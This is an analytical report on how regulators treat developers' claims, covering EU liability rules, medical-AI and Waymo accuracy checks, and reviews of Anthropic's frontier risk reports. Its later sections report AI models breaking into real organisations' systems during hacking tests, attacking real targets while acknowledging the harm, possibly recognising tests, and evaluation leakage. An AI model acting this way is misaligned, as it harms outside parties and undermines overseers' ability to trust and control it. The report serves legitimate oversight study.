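Suppose that in 2027 a company launches an AI system that learns when people are at home and runs their boiler to save energy. After a software update, it turns off the heating in one customer's house for three freezing days. The pipes burst, and repairs cost €12,000. The customer gives the court the temperature record from her app and complaints from other owners about the same update. This is probably enough to make her claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose its tests of the update and the system's logs.

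If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. Burst pipes are typical of a heating failure in freezing weather, so the court will probably also presume that the defect caused them. The customer then has to prove little more than the damage.

If the company complies, she may receive thousands of pages about a neural network. The preamble says she doesn't have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. But she still has to show that a defect is likely, for instance through an expert's finding that updated controllers turned off the heating in occupied houses much more often than those without the update.

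The company could rebut the presumptions with logs showing that the customer had turned off the heating herself, or that a power cut had stopped the boiler. It could not escape liability by proving that the controller worked properly when she bought it, because the company controlled the update. It would have a defence if it could prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, but its own ignorance would not be enough. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, since some faults may be impossible to find with current methods, but member states can exclude it for particular types of product.

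The company's own estimate of the risk is barely relevant here. It might have reported a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a failure per home each year. A regulator could have multiplied that by ten, but the resulting 1 in 10,000 would not help the court decide whether this controller flooded this house. The presumption settles a disputed fact about one accident and does not increase the €12,000 the customer recovers.

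Arguably, such presumptions are unfair to manufacturers, because some will pay for damage that their products did not cause. The counterargument is that without them, people with good claims will lose because they can't see how the product works. To limit the unfairness, the directive leaves the initial burden of proof on the claimant. If she relies only on the product's complexity, she must also show that a defect or its effect is likely. How well this balance works will depend on the courts, which have not yet decided any cases under the new rules.

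The directive also seems to leave a gap in the incentive to test. The company has to disclose evidence at its disposal, which can include compiling new documents from existing material, but the directive does not mention running new tests. A company that never tested its update would have nothing to withhold, so it might avoid the first presumption, although the customer could still rely on the others. The carbon levy has no such gap, because an importer without data pays on the default value whatever the reason. The children's factor for pesticides also applies when a company has not done the required studies.

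The directive is also limited as a model for AI regulation because it applies only after someone has been harmed. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for damage to property used exclusively for business.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims under national laws that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. If a claimant proved fault and it was reasonably likely that the fault had affected the system's output, the court could also have presumed a causal link between the two.

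The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Technology companies had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough and that a third set would add cost and confusion. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that withdrawing it would leave the law uncertain and benefit large technology companies.

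The gap that Voss and consumer groups worried about is real. If an AI system unfairly rejects a job applicant, she has suffered no injury and no damage to her property or data, so the Product Liability Directive does not help her. She has to rely on other laws, which differ between countries. But the withdrawn proposal would generally have required her to prove that somebody was at fault before the court presumed that the fault had affected the system's output. Proving fault might have been the hardest part of the case if the developers had followed every rule and still didn't understand why the system rejected her.

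## Medical AI and driverless cars: developer figures checked against outcomes

Outsiders have compared developers' claims with real outcomes for at least two kinds of AI product: software that many hospitals use to predict which patients will become seriously ill, and driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several American cities. The hospital software was often less accurate than its developer reported, though the gap varied widely. The main safety claim of Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, has held up well so far.

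### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores hospitals' patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who won't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A model with an AUC of 0.8 ranks one in five such pairs of patients in the wrong order.

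Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, it missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert for 18% of all patients. About one in eight patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

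A regulator could adjust 1 minus the AUC, which is the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Multiplying the AUC itself by ten would make no sense. Epic's range implied that the model ranked 17 to 24% of pairs wrongly, and the Michigan researchers found 37%, so the justified factor was between 1.5 and 2.2.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could get credit for predicting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Singh's team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters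 to patients. A later study supports this explanation. The model did no better than chance when it had only data from before sepsis patients received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

### Accuracy at other hospitals

The sepsis model was one of Epic's worst cases. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The last column below gives the factor that would have corrected Epic's figure for wrongly ranked pairs.

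| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside studies | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden decline on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.05 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 2.2 |

A bias correction requires errors that run in one direction, and all five favour Epic. But a uniform factor of 1.5, roughly the average, would overcorrect the figures for the first two tools and undercorrect those for the last two. Results also varied between hospitals. The sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital that applied the average correction still wouldn't know how well the model worked on its own patients. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such tools silently before anyone relies on them.

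The outside studies have biases too. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients, whose prospects are probably more similar and so harder to rank. The third covered older adults in general and found an AUC of 0.82, which would lower the factor to 1.6. But researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, in which case the true gaps are larger.

Radiology software also tends to lose accuracy at new sites. A 2022 review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng found that most deep-learning models did worse on outside data, according to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites what appears to be the same review and adds that almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

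More recent studies suggest that the gap persists in many areas. All six models in the 2025 radiology review did at least slightly worse on independent data. One of them, a fracture detector trained on younger patients, was much worse at recognising healthy bones in older people. In *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026), the median AUC was 0.81 for models tested on data from the same source as their training data and 0.75 for those tested elsewhere. Among models that predict how oesophageal cancer responds to treatment, accuracy on developers' own data rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while accuracy on outside data fell, according to the review *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026).

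The gap is not universal, however. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), a review of software that detects an eye disease, found no significant difference between studies with and without outside data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) found a smaller loss of performance in intensive care than earlier work had suggested, but warned that the AUC can hide serious failures. In a 2019 sepsis prediction contest, the AUC fell slightly at a new hospital, but the predictions there scored worse than making no predictions on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

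A model can be less accurate at a new hospital even when its developer reported its accuracy honestly. The developer tests the model on the patients it has, and the new hospital may have older patients, different scanners or different habits of ordering tests. A regulator can respond by accepting the developer's figure only for settings like the one where the model was tested, and by asking for a new test elsewhere.

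### A new version that matched its claims

In 2022 Epic released a second sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, which means that given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the pair wrongly 14 to 17% of the time. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, or 8 to 18% of pairs ranked wrongly. A regulator who had learned from the first version and doubled Epic's error rate would have expected 28 to 34%.

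All four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, so this result doesn't cover hospitals that use it untuned. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 10 to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version in two ways on the same patients at three Boston-area hospitals, with very different results. The first test used one score per stay, which was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The second test checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly prediction. The AUC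 fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The first method makes results look better because it ignores false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Most patients without sepsis also go home within hours, so they have little time to set off an alarm. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, though its results depend on the chosen time window. In the four health systems, a similar check with a twelve-hour window gave 0.75 to 0.85. A developer could truthfully report either figure, so a regulator would need to specify the method before deciding on any discount.

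### Waymo's injury crashes

Waymo claims its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It then raises the number of crashes to account for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. These steps are reasonable, but they give Waymo's researchers several chances to make human drivers look worse. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, for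 example, the reduction would be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash involving a driverless car and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer in which someone was hurt.

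The human injury rate in the IIHS study was only 1.49 per million miles, well under half of Waymo's figure for human drivers. If a sceptic compares that lower rate with the 0.67 for Waymo's own cars, Waymo still has 55% fewer injury crashes per mile. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its rate includes minor injuries that many people would never report, and the periods and cities also differ.

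Outsiders can check much of this. Companies have to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes a list of the reports it counted. The mileage comes only from Waymo, but if Waymo had overstated it by 10%, the reduction would still be 80% instead of 82%. The crash descriptions are harder to check, because companies had blacked out part of nearly all of them and the whole of some.

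The claim is also narrower than "safer than people". It leaves out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would do better than average. The advantage also varied by place. Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and about as many in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The sample is also too small to show much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

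These limits affect the claim's scope more than its truth. If a regulator doubled Waymo's reported crash rate, the cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Their advantage would disappear only if the regulator multiplied the rate by 5.6. Multiplying it by ten would make the cars look almost 80% more dangerous than human drivers, which neither Waymo's data nor the independent study supports.

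### Comparisons that favour the product

Tesla's safety figures have been more controversial. For years the company published the average distance its cars travelled per crash when drivers were supervising its driver-assistance software, and compared it with the average for all American cars. Critics objected that people use such software mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and that Tesla mainly counted crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar restraints, while the national average included milder ones.

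The choice of roads can greatly affect a comparison of crash rates. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and four on other roads, and do 30% of their driving on freeways. They average 3.1 crashes per million miles. A driver-assistance system that crashes exactly as often as humans on each type of road, but does 90% of its driving on freeways, averages 1.3. Its maker could truthfully advertise 58% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

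In this example, a factor of 2.4 would correct the figure, but a regulator could calculate it only by knowing how the miles divide between types of road. With that information, it could compare the crash rates directly and wouldn't need the factor. The remedy for selective presentation is therefore to set the terms of the comparison in advance and require the underlying data. A discount based on past errors is less effective because the developer can choose a different favorable comparison next time.

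Other driverless car companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, which makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute wants mileage reports to be compulsory. Until they are, a regulator could use a penalty default by assuming a high crash rate for any company that doesn't publish its miles.

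### The cost of doubting a sound claim

When a regulator discounts an accurate claim, people may keep using something more dangerous. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving about four million miles a week. By that estimate, if a tenfold factor had kept a fleet of that size off the road for a year, about 45 more such crashes would have happened.

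That estimate is Waymo's own, and it assumes that each driverless mile replaces a human-driven one. Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse the benefit if they add to traffic. But delaying robotaxis also does harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people they would have spared. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

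A hospital that distrusted Epic's second sepsis model because of the first might have kept using the first, which more than 100 organisations still used in August 2025. The new model was better in all four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. With both models set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the patients the new one flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old one.

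Trusting a weak claim can also delay a useful technology. Uber's driverless programme shut down after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, as did Cruise's after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

The right amount of caution also changes as evidence accumulates. In 2020 Waymo's cars drove only about 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix. At the human rate in the IIHS study, they would have had about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record would have been almost no evidence of safety. A large safety margin was reasonable then, but it would be hard to defend for the same kind of driving after 271 million miles.

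## Frontier developers' risk reports and what outside reviewers found

The catastrophes that frontier AI developers write about have not happened, so reviewers can't compare forecasts with outcomes as they can for Waymo's crashes. They can still examine a developer's argument, check its facts and rerun its tests. The fullest record of such checks is for Anthropic's reports, which the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed since 2025.

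### Ratings without probabilities

In a *risk report*, an AI developer makes its case for how much risk its models pose, given its safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that uses it, making a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds up a technical field dangerously fast | Very low |
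| Individuals or small groups use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use AI to create new kinds | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gives no probability for any of these phrases in its summary, and no frontier developer appears to have published a scale that would. Anthropic also uses the phrases loosely, rating three of the four risks "very low" and then calling all four "low" in the same summary. METR did much the same in 2025, when it agreed that a risk was "very low" in the body of a review and "low" in the opening summary. Neither description is false, since a very low risk is also low, but in August 2026 Anthropic reported a move from "very low" to "low" as a change for the worse. That move could be a tenfold increase, if "very low" means 1 in 100,000 a year and "low" means 1 in 10,000, or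 a doubling, if they mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500.

In its August risk report, Anthropic came closer to calculating risk. Its main concern there is *misalignment*, roughly a model acting in ways that its developer would find unethical or clearly objectionable. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic divides this risk into parts and defines each as the chance that a problem exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

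Anthropic expresses likelihoods in words. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) calls one form of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, each of which makes it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This conclusion can be sound if the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose the odds start out even, and each line alone would cut the chance to 20%, dividing the odds by four. Four independent lines would divide the odds by 256, leaving a chance of about 0.4%. But if all four share a weakness, for example because the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the chance could stay close to 20%. Readers can't tell from the words alone which case applies.

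Developers also publish their safety test scores in system cards, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) calls *model reports*. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman examined such documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety, or what result would have changed their minds.

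OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI noted that its score on the fourth was close to the maximum. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not explain how it had reached that view. DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance. The companies' conclusions may have been right, but outsiders couldn't tell from the scores. A regulator couldn't have applied a discount to the scores either. OpenAI's Deep Research, for example, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and multiplying that figure by a discount factor would not give a probability of harm.

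### METR's reviews of Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's series of risk reports began with a pilot in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, then a few months old, as very low but not fully negligible. They called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it described the level of risk without claiming that the risk met a target set in advance.

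For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers spent about two months with unredacted drafts, internal material and written answers from Anthropic. They agreed with Anthropic's risk rating. Their first draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. METR defines a significant issue as one that adds real uncertainty to a claim without threatening the main conclusion. Two of the final three concerned overconfidence, one about how reliably the model's written reasoning would reveal bad motives and the other about whether the model had recognised Anthropic's tests as tests. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

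METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of factual assumptions. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Readers could not have found the error in that answer from the argument alone, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report.

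Anthropic released the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. It again rated the sabotage risk very low but not negligible, although the model was more capable than Opus 4. METR accepted this rating too in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to consider that evidence, but a regulator deciding before release would not have had it.

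METR gave its harshest verdict in May, on the section about automated research in Anthropic's February report. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had by then become too easy to distinguish between models, so the "very low" rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, as many as 17% of comparable staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR also criticised the survey's wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing that people judge such questions badly. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

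METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that without other evidence it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not carry out research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating such work.

The review is evidence that Anthropic's estimate was poorly supported. That is a reason for a safety margin or a penalty default, but a bias correction would require evidence that the estimate was too low, which the review does not provide.

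By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from automated research from very low to low. Its models had changed since February. An unreleased system called Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time, and Claude was writing a large majority of the company's production code. Anthropic was also less confident than before, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. METR had accepted the February rating on independent evidence, so there is little reason to think that rating was wrong.

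METR also agreed with the August rating, but had a different complaint. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Such a dispute could matter more than one about a rating if crossing the threshold obliges the company to act.

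Anthropic had also rewritten the thresholds. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models do not meet the new threshold but may give such groups significant help, which means they might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz found the new focus reasonable as the main scenario but worried about considering nothing else. A default discount wouldn't address this change, because Anthropic changed the threshold rather than its estimate.

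### The filters that were off for eleven months

The clearest case of a wrong rating concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters intended to stop its models from helping anyone make such weapons had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic found that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

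Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. It has now raised its rating for that period from very low to low. The models were the same, and only Anthropic's knowledge of its safeguards had changed, so the original rating was wrong.

To assess how serious the gap was, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of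 the conversations were short.

This is fairly reassuring, but 30 is a small sample, and finding no misuse in it is compatible with misuse in up to about 9% of the red-teaming conversations. The search also relied on a model to detect the harmful conversations. Anthropic concluded more broadly that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

Access controls also failed on the same platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had been using models without permission. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable and was exposed for about two weeks without the biological filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took the models themselves or reached customer data.

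A safety margin on the overall biology rating could have allowed for mistakes like these. But a multiplier on each listed danger would have missed the contractor platforms, which were not on the list, just as it would miss a chemical that no one had studied. METR's reviews of Anthropic's February documents covered sabotage and automated research, not biological weapons.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

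Anthropic's decision to raise its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low, which got most of the headlines in August, is harder to classify. Anthropic attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". It raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, so the rating already included a safety margin of one step. A regulator that discounted the rating by default would be adding a second margin to the first.

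Mowshowitz thinks that "low" is the right rating and that it follows from the report's own reasoning. Anthropic rates the risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment as low, and the overall risk, which includes this one, can't be lower.

The incidents themselves bear on whether the earlier rating was wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into real organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic announced three of the cases on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

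An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during testing in January. Neither Anthropic, which rated the model's risk "very low" in February, nor METR, which accepted that rating in March, appears to have known about the break-in, so both assessments lacked relevant evidence. The incident doesn't prove the rating wrong, because a break-in during a botched exercise is far less serious than a catastrophe. METR's remark that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident also remains correct, because the break-in happened in testing.

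It also weakens Anthropic's argument that it would probably notice if its models were seriously misaligned. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic did not notice real break-ins until it reviewed old transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, makes a similar complaint in a letter. By Anthropic's account at the time, the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January case took even longer to find, and came to light in August because Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

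Some evidence also suggests that newer models behaved worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's own investigators reran the exercise in simulation and reported that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models.

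The rise from very low to low therefore probably happened both because the newer models gave more reason for concern and because some of the older evidence had gone unread. Without numbers, nobody can say how much each contributed.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review its misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review called the section candid and largely faithful, but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. It criticised Anthropic for removing from the public version all mention of one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. It also said that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the rating. As the review acknowledged, an AI model is hardly an independent judge of its own developer, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

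### Retests of capability scores

A developer can also underestimate a model by testing it badly. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform at its best, for instance by giving it suitable tools and enough attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it will be in the hands of a determined user. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind any claim that a model has passed its safety tests. They think developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify it for harm that a model causes on its own.

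AI Lab Watch collected three cases in which a different method gave a very different score.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (Claude Sonnet 3.6) | 0.21, from Anthropic | 0.51, from METR | Probably elicitation |
| One set of cybersecurity tests on a Meta model | 5%, from Meta | 100%, from other researchers | Elicitation |
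| DeepMind's one test of AI research ability | About 0.15, from DeepMind | About 0.72, also from DeepMind | Several attempts instead of one |

In the first case, Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes the reason was that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, and complains that the company didn't explain. Whatever the reason, the gap between the two testers was large compared with the differences between models that the test was supposed to measure. Anthropic scored the next model, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, so the testers' scores differed by ten times as much as the two models' scores did.

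Meta had argued that its tests ruled out dangerous hacking abilities. That argument failed when better elicitation raised the score on one set of tests twentyfold, though Stein-Perlman agrees that the model was not dangerous. As with METR's review of the research survey, the conclusion held up even though the reasoning behind it was flawed. Regulators therefore can't use such ratios directly as discount factors, since a twentyfold error in a test score need not mean a twentyfold error in the risk.

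In the DeepMind case, the company recalculated the score itself, so it is not really an outside correction. The case shows how much a score depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task on 15% of its tries will solve it at least once in eight tries 73% of the time (1 − 0.85<sup>8</sup>). Anthropic once planned to give its models ten tries and count a single success as a pass, reasoning that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved easily. Whether the success rate per try or the chance of at least one success is more relevant depends on the danger. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying, while somebody following laboratory instructions may not find out until much later, if at all. A regulator would have to specify the number of attempts before comparing developers, just as with the two ways of scoring Epic's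 sepsis model.

All of these figures come from 2025 or earlier. Such retests have probably become less useful for the strongest models, because a test on which every model scores near the maximum can neither reveal poor elicitation nor rule out danger. The outside checks of 2026 mostly reviewed judgements, such as whether a model had crossed a threshold. In one of them, METR's tests of Opus 4.6 supported Anthropic's rating better than Anthropic's own survey had.

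The review by Mythos 5 noted that some of Anthropic's evaluations had leaked into its training data. A model that has already seen the questions in a capability test may look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, while one that has seen a test of its behaviour may look safer than it is.

### Who gets reviewed, and for what

Almost all of this evidence is about Anthropic. When Bowman and colleagues published the pilot report in October 2025, they knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. In August 2026 The Next Web found that no rival had published anything similar about failures in its own safeguards. A company that writes such reports and invites outsiders to criticise them is probably more careful than average. If so, other developers' ratings may be less reliable than Anthropic's, and its record would be a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

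But a company that looks for its mistakes and publishes them will appear to make more of them. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. His view depended on Anthropic not having left out the worst. A regulator who set each developer's discount by counting its published errors would penalize disclosure and give the most trust to developers that had published none.

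The known errors all made the developer's models or safeguards look better. Anthropic understated the pressure on its model's reasoning, counted a missing survey answer as a no, believed its filters were on when they were off, and overlooked a break-in, though the survey answer can't have made much difference. Part of this pattern comes from how people find errors, so it is weaker evidence than it appears of a consistent bias that would justify a correction. Reviewers search for dangers that the developer has missed, and developers are unlikely to announce that a safeguard worked better than expected. Stein-Perlman describes his elicitation examples as cherry-picked, so we would learn little about developers in general by averaging them.

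Reviewers have not shown that the ratings were too low. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, and did not find any of the four too high either. Developers can be too pessimistic, and they sometimes treat a model as dangerous because they can't rule the danger out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and biological weapons in 2025. But reviewers have less reason to look for excessive pessimism, which also matters less to the public.

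METR's agreement would count for more if METR had always been free to investigate and publish. In 2025 it interviewed one employee, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. As late as October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

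More recent terms for outside reviewers are better. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. It removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it lists the important evidence it could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but readers cannot check whether they would have interpreted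 it differently.

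## What frontier AI rules now do with developers' claims

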